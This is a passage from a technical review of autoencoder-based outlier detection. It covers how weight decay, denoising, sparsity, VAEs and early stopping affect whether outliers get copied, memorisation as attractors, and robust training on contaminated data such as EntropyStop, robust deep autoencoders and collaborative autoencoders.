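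Nonlinear networks have no such formula, but Fumero and colleagues give a bound. If the activation functions never stretch their input, as is true of ReLU and tanh, then

‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖,

where L is the number of layers and the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Weight decay pushes the right-hand side down. This makes very steep slopes expensive, including those that an encoder would need in order to copy a whole square through a single code value. But the product cannot fall far below 1 in a useful autoencoder, because the copy must still change by about as much as the input when one inlier replaces another. A bound of 1 on the overall stretch does not tell the network which directions to ignore.

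### Denoising and contractive training

A denoising autoencoder receives a training input with random noise added and learns to return the clean version. If the noise ε is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate, the loss is

E‖x − r(x + ε)‖²,

where E denotes the average over the training data and the noise. A contractive autoencoder receives clean inputs, and its loss contains a penalty on the sensitivity of the encoder:

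E[‖x − r(x)‖² + λ‖J_f(x)‖²],

where ‖J_f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian.

The two methods are closely related. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, showed that for small noise the denoising loss is approximately

E[‖x − r(x)‖² + σ²‖J(x)‖²],

which is a contractive loss with the penalty on the whole network instead of the encoder. The identity mapping no longer has zero loss. It returns the noise along with the input, which costs σ² for every input dimension. To do better, the network must keep its derivatives near 1 along the manifold, where neighbouring inliers need different copies, and reduce them across it.

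If a linear network copies a direction of variance v with factor c, that direction contributes v(1 − c)² + σ²c² to the denoising loss, which is smallest when c = v/(v + σ²). This factor never reaches zero, so noise weakens the copying of low-variance directions without dropping them. With σ² = 1, the outlier on the strong direction has a squared error of 0.157 and the inlier on the weak one has 0.222. The gap is smaller than under weight decay, but the outlier still has the lower error. *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* (2018) shows that noise of variance σ² has the same effect as weight decay of strength vσ²/(v + σ²). Since this strength depends on v, no single amount of weight decay can reproduce the effect of noise in every direction.

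### The error follows the slope of log density

Alain and Bengio's main result describes what a denoising autoencoder learns when it is flexible enough to represent any function and has unlimited training data. The best copy of an input is then a weighted average of all the clean inputs that could have produced it, with more weight on the likelier ones. If p is the density of the inliers and σ is small, this average satisfies

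r(x) − x ≈ σ² ∇log p(x).

The gradient ∇log p(x) points in the direction where log density rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. The copy is therefore the input moved slightly towards higher density. The same formula holds for the contractive loss on the whole network. For a Gaussian with variance v, the gradient is −x/v, which gives the copying factor 1 − σ²/v. This factor matches the linear denoising result for small σ, and it is also the weight-decay factor with λ = σ².

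The squared reconstruction error follows directly:

e(x) ≈ σ⁴ ‖∇log p(x)‖².

Reconstruction error measures the steepness of log density at x, not its value. Alain and Bengio note that this contradicts an earlier interpretation of reconstruction error as an energy, which is negative log density up to a constant.

For example, if half the inliers come from a Gaussian centred at −3 and half from one centred at 3, both with unit variance, the slope of the log density is −x + 3 tanh(3x). The table gives the density at five positions, as a fraction of its peak value, and the resulting squared error in units of σ⁴.

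| Position x | Relative density | Slope of log density | Squared error / σ⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midpoint) | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 3 (peak) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.14 | −2 | 4 |

The density at the midpoint is about 1/45 of the density at a peak, yet the network reconstructs the midpoint perfectly. An ordinary inlier at 4 has a larger error, although the density there is 27 times that at the midpoint. Changing the noise level σ does not raise the midpoint's error because, by symmetry, the best reconstruction of the midpoint is the midpoint itself at any σ.

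Alain and Bengio observed the same thing in a trained network in 2012. Their inliers lay along a spiral in the plane, and the code had 1,000 values for a two-value input, so only the noise kept the network from copying everything. Near the spiral, the network moved points towards the nearest arm. Halfway between two arms, where the direction of movement reverses, the error was close to zero. They trained the network several times and showed the two most visually appealing results, so the experiment illustrates the effect but doesn't show how regularly it occurs. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, notes more generally that the gradient can vanish at local minima of the density as well as at maxima.

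In *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016) built a network that computes an energy E(x), defined its reconstruction as x − ∇E(x), and trained it by denoising. The squared reconstruction error is then ‖∇E(x)‖², and both the energy and the error can serve as outlier scores. They give a one-dimensional example in which the energy detects an outlier near its peak but the error misses it. How much this matters in many dimensions is open to argument. They still consider the error a reasonable score, because the probability that an outlier lies near such a peak shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

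That argument is sound for outliers scattered at random, but an outlier can escape detection whenever its gradient is no larger than an inlier's, even if it is not near zero. Suppose the two clusters have 99 further coordinates, all standard normal. A typical inlier then has a squared error of about 100σ⁴, with a standard deviation of about 14σ⁴. An input at the midpoint of the first coordinate, with ordinary values in the other 99, has a squared error of about 99σ⁴. Even at the steepest position between the clusters, the first coordinate contributes only about 5σ⁴, which is too small to stand out from the variation among inliers. Density would also separate these inputs only weakly, but on average it would be lower at the midpoint than at an inlier.

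Detectors still use the slope as a score. *ReFP-AD* (2026), a method for images, maps image features into a better-behaved space and then scores each patch by the length of the energy gradient. The paper's stated reason is that outliers have higher energy than inliers, but that alone does not justify the score, because a point of high energy can have a small gradient. The method therefore depends on the learned energy not being flat where outliers fall.

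The formula is also of little use for inputs far from the training data. It holds in the limit of small noise, where training includes almost no inputs away from the manifold. Alain and Bengio found that a network trained this way could move inputs in those regions towards places with no data. Larger noise covers more of the space but blurs the density that the network learns. The error is also tiny when σ is small. With σ = 0.1, an input where the slope is 2 has a squared error of 0.0004, and error from ordinary imperfections in training could easily exceed that.

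### Noise that pulls towards the identity

Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, object to shrinking the Jacobian at all. A penalty on its size favours a flat response, which conflicts with the need to reproduce fine detail in normal regions. They add the same Gaussian noise to the input and to the target, so that the network must preserve the noise instead of removing it. For small noise, and ignoring a term that vanishes as the fit improves, this adds the penalty

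σ²‖J(x̂) − I‖²,

where x̂ is the training input before the noise is added. The penalty pulls the Jacobian towards the identity matrix instead of towards zero.

On its own, this would be a poor regulariser for outlier detection, because the identity mapping satisfies the new objective perfectly. It works because Bauer and Müller also paste artificial defects into the training images and require the network to remove them. The noise preserves normal texture, and the defects train the network not to copy anomalies. The full method reached an image-level AUROC of 0.999 on the industrial photographs of MVTec-AD.

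Limiting an autoencoder's capacity can improve outlier detection, but it does not guarantee that the model will not copy outliers. On chest X-rays, a narrower code raised the AUROC substantially. Bauer and Müller also argue that a narrower bottleneck or a sparsity penalty cannot stop an autoencoder from copying outliers, because neither changes the reconstruction objective. However, a capacity limit can still affect copying because it changes which function achieves the lowest loss.

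### Sparsity

A sparse autoencoder can have a wide code, but a penalty keeps most of the code values at or near zero for any one input. The penalty is usually the sum of the absolute code values, but it can instead keep each unit's average activity close to a small target. Fumero and colleagues explain the effect of sparsity through the Jacobian, because a ReLU unit that is off has a derivative of zero and small changes in the input cannot pass through it.

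If an input activates five of 100 code units, its reconstruction can change in at most five independent directions as the input varies slightly. With a linear decoder, the part of the learned manifold where inliers are reconstructed therefore consists of flat pieces, each with few dimensions. Together, these pieces can follow a complicated set of inliers more closely than a single five-dimensional plane can.

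The weakness of the sparsity penalty is that it limits how many units are active, but not which units are active together. Suppose every inlier uses either units 1 and 2 or units 3 and 4. An outlier that uses units 1 and 3 is just as sparse, and the decoder can reproduce it just as well.

### The variational autoencoder

The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean μ and a variance s² for every code value. During training, the decoder receives a random sample from that Gaussian instead of a fixed number. The loss is

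E‖x − g(z)‖² + β · KL,

where z is the sampled code and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the code's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. For one code value it equals ½(μ² + s² − ln s² − 1). The weight β sets the strength of the regularisation. At β = 0 the encoder can reduce s² to zero, which gives an ordinary autoencoder. A larger β makes the codes of different inputs overlap, so the decoder has to produce similar outputs for neighbouring codes.

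The linear case can again be solved one direction at a time. When the decoder receives the mean code, the copying factor comes out as

c = 1 − β/(2v),

and the network stops using any direction with v below β/2. This is the weight-decay formula with λ = β/2. Kunin and colleagues point out the same cut-off in probabilistic PCA, the statistical model to which a linear VAE corresponds. With β = 2, the two-direction example gives the same errors as before, 0.16 for the outlier and 0.5 for the inlier, and the same wrong ranking.

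But the KL term contains the information the error lacks. The part of it that varies with the input, βμ²/2, is 15.84 for the outlier and 0.5 for the inlier. Adding the squared errors gives 16 and 1, which are exactly the squared distances from the mean in standard deviations, so the sum ranks the two inputs correctly. For a linear VAE, this works in every direction the network keeps. A deep VAE has no such guarantee, because its encoder can assign an ordinary code to an unusual input.

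### Early stopping

Stopping the training early also limits flexibility, because a network does not learn all directions at the same speed. In a linear autoencoder that starts from small, balanced weights, the copying factor of a direction with variance v grows according to

dc/dt = 2vc(1 − c),

in suitable units of time. The factor stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and then levels off at 1. A direction with variance 100 goes through this curve 50 times faster than one with variance 2. If both factors start at 0.01 and training stops at t = 1, the strong direction has a factor indistinguishable from 1, while the weak one has reached only 0.36. The outlier on the strong direction then has practically no error, and the inlier on the weak direction has a squared error of 0.83.

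Early stopping therefore acts much like choosing a latent dimension in PCA, keeping high-variance directions and leaving out low-variance ones. It is useful when outliers differ from inliers in low-variance directions. Its effect also depends on the other methods used with it. *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders* shows that weight decay delays the start of learning in every direction, whereas noise does not. Weight decay with λ = 1 halves the early growth rate in the direction with variance 2, so a network stopped after the same number of steps has learned less of that direction.

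Something similar happens in nonlinear networks. Fumero and colleagues repeatedly encoded and decoded inputs with a convolutional autoencoder at different stages of its training on handwritten digits. At the start of training, every input ended at the same point. The number of different endpoints then grew, and it levelled off when the test loss did. This suggests that a network distinguishes few kinds of input early in training.

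### Networks with little regularisation

Without a bottleneck or any penalty, many functions reproduce the training data perfectly. Which one a network learns depends on its architecture and training. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) studied this with networks that were wide enough to represent the identity mapping and had no weight decay. They trained a 20-layer convolutional network, a 10-layer fully connected network and a single-layer fully connected network on 60,000 handwritten digits. All three copied new digits well, but only the convolutional network came reasonably close to the identity on other patterns.

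All three networks were trained on the same clean data and had similar success on inliers, but one copies non-digits and the other two do not. This difference determines whether reconstruction error can flag non-digits as outliers. Zhang and colleagues judged the copying from example outputs and did not measure AUROC.

Their analysis of a single convolutional layer suggests why. The layer applies one small filter at every position, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a 5 by 5 filter 784 patches to train on, each with only 25 values. Once the patches are varied enough to span all 25 dimensions, the only filter that reproduces every central pixel is the one that copies it. The layer then copies every image, including those unlike anything in training. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output pixels, so it cannot transfer what it learns from one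 position to another. After training on one image, it copies the part of a new input that is proportional to that image and passes the rest through its random initial weights.

Depth affects whether a network learns to copy its input. When trained on a single digit, convolutional networks with up to five layers came close to the identity function, whereas one with 20 layers returned the training digit whatever the input. Networks of intermediate depth behaved like edge detectors. When trained on 60,000 digits, the 20-layer network also came close to the identity, so training on more inliers can push a network towards copying everything.

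Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, found a different kind of memorisation in networks with far more weights than their small training sets required. These networks stored training examples as attractors. An attractor is a fixed point, meaning an input the network reproduces exactly, that nearby inputs approach when the network's output is repeatedly fed back in as input. A fixed point is an attractor if every eigenvalue of the network's Jacobian there is below 1 in absolute value. A fully connected network with ten layers stored all 500 of its training photographs this way. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues repeated the process from 40,000 other photographs, every endpoint they found was a training image.

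Deeper networks stored more training examples as attractors. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks 512 units wide on 100 digits, the network with one hidden layer stored none of the digits, the one with 11 layers stored 24, and the one with 31 layers stored 99. No penalty encouraged the networks to store examples, so the effect came from the training procedure itself.

An autoencoder can memorise its training data and still reconstruct a new input with little error. In one network that had memorised 2,000 digits, a single pass could return a new digit almost unchanged, and only repeated passes led to a training example. The usual outlier score uses a single pass, so it can miss this kind of memorisation. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) reports deep nonlinear autoencoders that turned nearly arbitrary images into training examples in one pass. For these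 networks, the reconstruction error is the distance from the input to some stored example. If that example is the nearest one, the score is that of a nearest-neighbour detector, which is a reasonable method.

### Small noise and finite training sets

Perfect denoising on a finite training set would also produce a nearest-neighbour detector. The best reconstruction of a noisy input is then a weighted average of the training examples, and as the noise shrinks, all the weight goes to the nearest one. Zeno, Ongie and colleagues (2023), in *How do Minimum-Norm Shallow Denoisers Look in Function Space?*, showed that real networks learn something smoother. They analysed networks with one hidden ReLU layer and a direct linear connection from input to output, and asked which function fits the data with the smallest weights, leaving the linear connection out of the penalty. Without noise, the answer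 is the identity mapping, which the linear connection can provide without any penalty, but even a little noise makes the answer a very different function.

They derived it exactly for one-dimensional inputs. Suppose the two training values are −3 and 3, and noise shifts each by up to 1 unit in either direction. The network returns −3 for every input up to −2 and 3 for every input from 2 upwards. Between −2 and 2, its output is the straight line r(x) = 1.5x. The squared error grows without limit beyond the training values, reaching 9 at x = 6. Between the training values it never exceeds 1, and it is zero at the midpoint. The derivation assumes only two points, some noise and small weights, with no density, yet it predicts the same undetected outlier as the case of two Gaussians.

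### What repeated copying reveals

Unlike a peak, the midpoint between two clusters is unstable. In the two-Gaussian example with σ² = 0.1, an outlier at 0.05 moves by 0.04 in one pass, while an inlier at 4 moves by 0.1, so the outlier has the lower reconstruction error and looks more normal. If each reconstruction is repeatedly fed back into the network, both inputs end near 3, and the outlier has moved about 2.95 units in total, compared with about 1 for the inlier.

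Fumero and colleagues turned this idea into a detector in 2025. It repeatedly decodes and re-encodes an input's code, and scores the input by the average distance between the codes along this path and the nearest attractor of the training data. They tested it on a large masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of photographs, using ImageNet photographs as inliers and images from four other collections as outliers. Ordinary reconstruction error had an AUROC of about 0.5 on three of the collections and 0.24 on the fourth. The path score had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.93 on all four.

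Part of the improvement may come from comparing each input with stored training data, here the attractors of 2,000 images. Fumero and colleagues included a nearest-neighbour score on the original codes as a baseline, with AUROCs from 0.32 to 0.89. This was a weak baseline because it averaged the distance over 2,000 neighbours, which blurs local detail.

Their theoretical explanation is also weaker than the experiment. They extend Alain and Bengio's result to the code, claiming that the step from a code to its re-encoded version is proportional to the gradient of log density among codes, but the supporting lemma shows only that the step points toward higher density. The theorem also assumes that the map is contractive throughout a region. Such a map can have only one fixed point there, so the theorem does not cover a region that contains two clusters.

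An autoencoder can memorise its training examples because it has too little capacity to represent anything else, as well as for the usual reason, that it has enough capacity to store them all. Fumero and colleagues trained 30 convolutional autoencoders on three image datasets, with codes of 2 to 512 values. Those with the narrowest codes, up to about 16 values, had attractors that closely resembled individual training images, and they reconstructed new images poorly. Networks with a code of 128 values also memorised when the training set was small.

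## Outliers hidden in the training data

The memorisation experiments had no outliers in their training data. When the training data does contain outliers, a network can memorise them too. In *EntropyStop*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on clean and contaminated versions of two datasets. The AUROC rose steadily until it levelled off when the training data was clean, but fluctuated widely when it was contaminated, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

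Training on contaminated data can still produce a useful detector, because a network usually learns to reconstruct inliers before outliers. The AUROC then rises early in training and may fall later. Some methods try to stop training before it falls, others reduce the influence of likely outliers during training, and others combine several networks so that they do not all fit the same outliers.

### Inlier priority

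Wang, Zeng and colleagues called the tendency of training to favour inliers "inlier priority" in their 2019 paper *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network*. Huang and colleagues give two reasons to expect it in an autoencoder.

One is the inliers' share of the loss. With a contamination rate of η, the loss is

L = (1 − η) L_in + η L_out,

where L_in and L_out are the average errors of inliers and outliers. With η = 0.05, lowering the average inlier error by some amount reduces the loss 19 times as much as lowering the average outlier error by the same amount. This advantage wears off as training succeeds. Once the average outlier error is 19 times the average inlier error, the two groups contribute equally to the loss, and further progress depends more and more on fitting the outliers.

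The other reason is the direction of the gradients. Let gᵢ be the gradient of input i's error with respect to the network's weights, and let ḡ be the average gradient over the batch. A small training step against ḡ lowers the error of input i in proportion to

|gᵢ| cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between gᵢ and ḡ. Inliers resemble each other, so their gradients tend to point in similar directions and ḡ points roughly the same way. Scattered outliers have gradients that point in many directions and partly cancel, so a step along the average does little for any one of them.

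A linear autoencoder makes both effects easy to calculate, because it learns a direction at a speed proportional to the variance of the training data in that direction. Suppose the inliers have variance 20 in one direction, 0.5 in another and none in a third. The outliers are 5% of the data and have the same variances in those first two directions, but they lie 5 units from the inliers along the third, half of them on each side. This gives the third direction a variance of 0.05 × 5² = 1.25. If the code has two values, training goes through these stages:

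| Stage of training | Directions copied (by variance) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.83 |
| Middle | 20 | 1.00 |
| End | 20 and 1.25 | 0.50 |

At the start of training, the outliers' displacement adds 25 to their squared error, but many inliers have errors that large because the network does not yet reproduce the direction in which they vary most. It learns that direction 16 times as fast as the outliers' direction, so for a while only the outliers have large errors. By the end, the network reproduces the displacement too, and the only remaining error is in the direction with variance 0.5, where inliers and outliers do not differ.

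If the same outliers were displaced by 5 units in 100 different directions instead of one, each of those directions would have a variance of 0.0125. The two-value code would never reproduce these displacements, and even a wider code would learn all the normal variation first.

### When inlier priority fails

The network can also learn to copy the outliers before the inliers. If the outliers in the example were 25 units away instead of 5, the variance in their direction would be 31.25, more than the 20 in the inliers' strongest direction. The network would then learn the outliers' direction first, and training would only make detection worse. At the start, when the network copies nothing, the outliers' distance alone would give an AUROC of almost 1. As the network learned their direction, the AUROC would fall to 0.5 and stay there. A dense group of outliers can cause this because its members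 share a direction, so their gradients add up instead of cancelling.

But inlier priority can hold even when the outliers form a dense cluster. In *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping*, an earlier version of the EntropyStop work, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) added three types of artificial outlier to 19 datasets, at contamination rates of 10% and 40%. Early stopping helped most with clustered outliers, improving the AUROC on almost all the datasets. The improvement was smaller but still significant for global outliers, which are scattered widely.

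The linear example suggests why early stopping helped most with clustered outliers. A network can learn a moderately sized cluster soon after the inliers, so full training makes those outliers much harder to detect. Scattered outliers are harder to learn even with long training, so stopping early makes less difference.

Local outliers were the main problem for early stopping. They lie at the edge of the normal data and have gradients much like those of inliers, so training reduces the reconstruction error of both together. At 10% contamination, early stopping raised the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.901, but the improvement was not significant. At 40%, it lowered the AUROC from 0.910 to 0.900.

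It is unclear how well the gradient argument transfers to autoencoders. Wang and colleagues made it for discriminative networks, which learn to sort inputs into classes. *E3Outlier*, the journal version (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), explains that their method creates artificial classes from the unlabelled data, so many inliers share the same learning target, whereas in an autoencoder each inlier is its own target. A reviewer of the original paper for the NeurIPS conference (2019) considered this difference the key reason autoencoder methods fail, and suggested an experiment to test it.

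The objection has some merit when inliers are diverse. In the linear example, the direction with variance 0.5 is normal variation, yet the network learns the outliers' direction first. Like outliers, rare kinds of inlier contribute little to the loss, and few other inputs have gradients similar to theirs.

### Stopping early without labels

If the AUROC peaks during training, stopping at the peak gives the best detector, but finding the peak directly requires labels. Huang and colleagues use the distribution of errors instead. After each training step, they compute the error eᵢ of every input in a fixed random sample and divide it by the total:

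uᵢ = eᵢ / Σⱼ eⱼ.

The loss entropy is then

H = −Σ uᵢ log uᵢ.

The measure is highest when all errors are equal and falls when a few inputs account for most of the total error. Multiplying every error by the same number does not change it, so it depends only on how the error is distributed across inputs, not on the total.

If nine inliers and one outlier all start with an error of 1, the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 2.30 and the AUROC is 0.5. If training reduces each inlier's error to 0.1 and leaves the outlier's at 1, the outlier has 53% of the total error, the entropy falls to 1.73 and the AUROC rises to 1. If the outlier's error then drops to 0.1, the entropy returns to 2.30 and the AUROC to 0.5. The total error fell throughout, so the loss alone would not have shown when the AUROC peaked.

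The simplest rule would be to stop when the entropy stops falling, but real entropy curves are jagged. EntropyStop therefore accepts a new minimum only if the curve has moved downwards fairly steadily since the last one. The procedure is:

1. Record the starting entropy as the current minimum H_min, and save the weights.
2. After each training step, compute the new entropy H and add its absolute change to a running total G.
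3. If H is below H_min and (H_min − H)/G is above a threshold R, make H the new minimum, save the weights and reset G to zero.
4. Stop after k steps in a row without a new minimum, and score the data with the saved weights.

If the entropy rises from 5.0 to 5.2 and then falls to 4.9, the net fall is 0.1 and the total movement is 0.5. The ratio is 0.2, so with R = 0.1 the rule accepts the new minimum. If the curve instead rises to 5.5 before reaching 4.95, the ratio is about 0.05 and the rule rejects it. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues used R = 0.1, k = 100 and a sample of 1,024 inputs. A high learning rate makes the entropy curve too jagged to follow, but a user can see this without labels.

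### The link between loss entropy and AUROC

Huang and colleagues give a proof that when the AUROC rises, the entropy is more likely than not to fall. They assume that outliers have a higher average error than inliers, that the AUROC is at least 0.5 but below 1, and that the total error keeps falling in small steps. They also assume that no single input accounts for more than about 37% of the total error.

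Two further assumptions in the proof are harder to accept. The first is that, for a random pair of one outlier and one inlier, the current order of their errors is independent of whether the gap between them is about to grow. The second is that when the AUROC rises, the gap grows for more than half of the pairs. But the AUROC depends only on the order within each pair, so it can rise because a few pairs change order, even while most gaps shrink.

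One step of the proof is also invalid. If one input's share of the total error rises more than another's, it doesn't follow that its error has risen more or fallen less. Suppose 10 outliers have an error of 10 each and 90 inliers an error of 1 each, and training reduces these errors to 5.1 and 0.5. The outliers' shares rise and the inliers' shares fall, even though each outlier's error fell by 4.9 and each inlier's by only 0.5. The link between entropy and AUROC may often hold in practice, but the support for it comes from experiments, not from this proof.

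Huang and colleagues trained an autoencoder for 300 iterations on Ionosphere, a dataset of 351 radar measurements, of which 35.9% are outliers. The AUROC peaked at iteration 49, the same iteration at which the entropy was lowest. By then the inliers' errors had dropped sharply while the outliers' remained large, even though the inliers outnumbered the outliers by less than two to one and so had only a small advantage in the loss.

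Across 47 tabular datasets, however, the match was less reliable. The entropy and the AUROC had a strong negative correlation on more than half of the datasets, but a weak or even positive one on the rest. The method relies on a negative correlation, but on campaign, a dataset of marketing calls, the correlation was 0.92. This did little harm because the AUROC stayed between 0.732 and 0.752 throughout training, so stopping at the right time could barely improve it.

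A more serious problem arises when many inputs labelled as inliers, which Huang and colleagues call pseudo inliers, have larger errors than the average outlier. On ALOI, an image dataset, there were always more than 13 pseudo inliers for every labelled outlier. The entropy can then fall because the error concentrates on unusual inliers, which does not help the detector find the labelled outliers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the labels sometimes cover only one type of outlier, or that the labelled outliers are not the kind an autoencoder detects. In either case, someone without labels would not know that the entropy was misleading.

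### Results of EntropyStop

In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared a single autoencoder, with and without early stopping, against two autoencoder ensembles. RandNet combines networks with randomly removed connections, and ROBOD combines networks with different settings. Every method trained on all the data, including the outliers, and then scored the same data. The table gives averages over the 47 datasets, with training times relative to the single autoencoder without early stopping, which ran for 250 passes through the data.

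| Method | AUROC | Average precision | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single autoencoder, full training | 0.741 | 0.299 | 1 |
| Single autoencoder, EntropyStop | 0.768 | 0.364 | 0.077 |
| RandNet | 0.728 | 0.358 | 23.05 |
| ROBOD | 0.736 | 0.360 | 3.51 |

EntropyStop had a significantly better AUROC than all three alternatives. Its average precision was significantly better than the fully trained autoencoder's but about the same as the ensembles'. The paper reports that it trained in under 2% of the time the ensembles took, but the averages in the table give 0.3% for RandNet and 2.2% for ROBOD. The share is far smaller when the times are summed over all datasets, because the largest datasets had the largest time savings. On some of these, training stopped before one full pass through the data.

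Early stopping raised the AUROC on 31 datasets, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on 15. On the wine dataset it rose from 0.608 to 0.807, whereas on magic, a dataset of telescope signals, it fell from 0.754 to 0.667. In a separate comparison of stopping points, mean average precision was 0.303 at the final iteration, 0.364 at the iteration EntropyStop chose and 0.420 at the best iteration, which was chosen using labels. EntropyStop thus achieved about half of the possible gain.

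The 2023 experiments suggest that training time also explains some of the sensitivity to other settings. Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 combinations of settings on Ionosphere. After full training, the mean AUROC was 0.878, with a standard deviation of 0.123 across settings. With EntropyStop, the mean was 0.944 and the standard deviation 0.009. Networks that learn at different speeds reach their highest AUROC at different times, so a fixed number of iterations doesn't suit them all. On two datasets of handwritten digits, though, the mean improved by less than 0.01.

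### The robust deep autoencoder

Early stopping leaves every outlier in the training data. Zhou and Paffenroth (2017), in *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, instead separate the data into two parts while the network trains. If X is the data matrix, with one input per row, they write

X = L + S,

where L is a part that the autoencoder can copy and S is a sparse remainder that should contain the outliers. The idea comes from robust PCA, which makes the same split with a flat subspace in place of the autoencoder. For detecting whole inputs that are outliers, they minimise

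‖L − g(f(L))‖ + λ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ‖,

where sᵢ is row i of S and ‖sᵢ‖ is its length. Because this penalty adds up unsquared lengths, it favours solutions in which most rows of S are exactly zero. The inputs whose rows are not zero are the predicted outliers.

Training alternates between the two parts:

1. Subtract S from X to get L. At the start S is zero, so L is the whole dataset.
2. Train the autoencoder on L by gradient descent.
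3. Replace L with the autoencoder's copies, and set S to X − L.
4. Shorten every row of S by λ, setting rows of length λ or less to zero.
5. Return to the beginning until L and S stop changing.

Suppose λ = 2. An inlier whose copy is 1 unit away gets a zero row and goes back into training unchanged. An outlier whose copy is 5 units away gets a row of length 3, so in the next round the network trains on a version of it that is only 2 units from the previous copy. The outlier still influences training, but the shorter distance limits how much it can shift the learned manifold towards itself.

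The penalty λ therefore controls how easily data can move into S. If it is very small, nearly every row of S is non-zero, so the autoencoder can reconstruct L easily but the method flags nearly everything. With a larger λ, fewer inliers end up in S, but outliers may stay in L. If λ is too large, S is zero, the method flags nothing and the network trains on the contaminated data. Choosing how much to regularise is still difficult, because it now means choosing λ.

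Zhou and Paffenroth tested this method on 4,859 handwritten fours mixed with 265 other digits. They measured the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged inputs that are outliers and the share of outliers that the method flags. The method's best F1-score was 0.64, compared with 0.37 for an isolation forest, which scores each input by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

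They chose λ by its F1-score, which requires labels, but they tuned the isolation forest's main setting the same way. They argue that the right λ depends on the inliers, not on the form of the outliers, but they did not test a way to choose it from inliers alone. The experiment also did not include an ordinary autoencoder, so it does not show how much the split itself contributed.

A version that penalises individual entries of S can remove damaged pixels instead of whole images. This version was compared with an ordinary autoencoder by training both on digits with randomly corrupted pixels and using their codes to classify the digits. When 80 to 300 of the 784 pixels were corrupted, the ordinary autoencoder's codes gave error rates up to 30% higher. With fewer than about 50 corrupted pixels there was little difference, and beyond about 300 neither network produced useful codes.

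Lindenbaum, Aizenbud and Kluger (2021), in *Probabilistic Robust Autoencoders for Outlier Detection*, object that shortening the rows means S need not contain actual inputs, and that the split makes it hard to train on small batches. They prefer to keep or exclude each input as a whole. Their loss is

Σᵢ bᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖² − λ Σᵢ bᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 if the network trains on input i and 0 if it does not. The subtracted term rewards keeping inputs, since otherwise the best solution would be to exclude them all. For a given autoencoder, it pays to keep an input exactly when its squared error is below λ. Searching all combinations of zeros and ones is impractical, so they replace each bᵢ with a noisy gate between 0 and 1 whose average position gradient descent can adjust. That learned position is then the outlier score.

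### Robust subspaces and collaborative training

Squared errors give distant outliers a large influence, which suggests using a loss that grows more slowly. The single number with the smallest total squared distance to nine 0s and one 10 is their mean, 1, but the number with the smallest total unsquared distance is their median, 0. Lai, Zou and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, apply this idea inside the network. Their encoder produces a wide code z, and a linear layer A then reduces it to ten values for the decoder. The loss includes the unsquared reconstruction error and a second term,

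Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − AᵀAzᵢ‖,

which measures how far the wide codes lie from a ten-dimensional flat subspace. A further penalty keeps AAᵀ close to the identity matrix, so that AᵀA acts as a projection. The encoder should learn to place inliers near the subspace, and because the distances are unsquared, a few distant codes cannot tilt it very much.

Lai and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained with unsquared errors performed about as well as one trained with squared errors, and that both did worse than the network with the extra layer. They tested mixtures with up to nine outliers for every ten inliers, and report state-of-the-art precision and recall on images and documents. They expect the extra layer to help only when the training data contains outliers, and the network to behave like an ordinary autoencoder when it doesn't.

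Collaborative autoencoders rely more directly on inlier priority. *RCA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains two networks from different random starting weights. In every small batch, each network selects the inputs with the lowest reconstruction errors, and the other network trains on that selection. A network trained on its own selection could settle too quickly on whatever it happened to reconstruct well at the start.

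At first the networks use the whole batch, because Liu and colleagues saw overfitting to outliers only after many passes through the data. The selected share then falls gradually to 1 − ε, where ε is the user's estimate of the contamination rate. With ε = 0.1 and batches of 100, each network eventually trains on 90 inputs at a time. Each input's score is its average error over several passes through both networks, with some units randomly switched off.

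Liu and colleagues tested the method on two crescent-shaped groups of inliers with outliers scattered uniformly around them. When 40% of the data were outliers, an ordinary autoencoder no longer followed the crescents, but the collaborative pair did. Across 18 real datasets, the pair had a higher AUROC than an ordinary autoencoder on 15 and a higher AUROC than an isolation forest on 10. The full method also beat a version without sample selection on 16 of the 18 datasets, so the improvement did not come only from averaging two networks.

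Setting the estimate ε 0.1 too high or too low changed the AUROC only slightly on most datasets, but on the musk dataset an estimate that was too low reduced the AUROC from 1.000 to 0.809. Liu and colleagues also prove that the method can recover a solution that ranks inliers below outliers, but the proof requires each input's loss to be strongly convex in the weights, which is not true of deep networks. Selection can help only if outliers already tend to have larger errors. If both networks first learn a distant cluster of outliers, each will select those outliers to train the other and discard inliers.

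### RandNet and the limits of averaging

An ensemble combines several autoencoders, each of which will fit some outliers, and is designed so that different networks fit different ones. RandNet (2017) removes random connections from each autoencoder and combines their errors into one score. Lindenbaum and colleagues point out that this can require training hundreds of networks, which takes a lot of computation and memory. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, even a ten-network version took 23 times as long as a single autoencoder and had a slightly lower mean AUROC.

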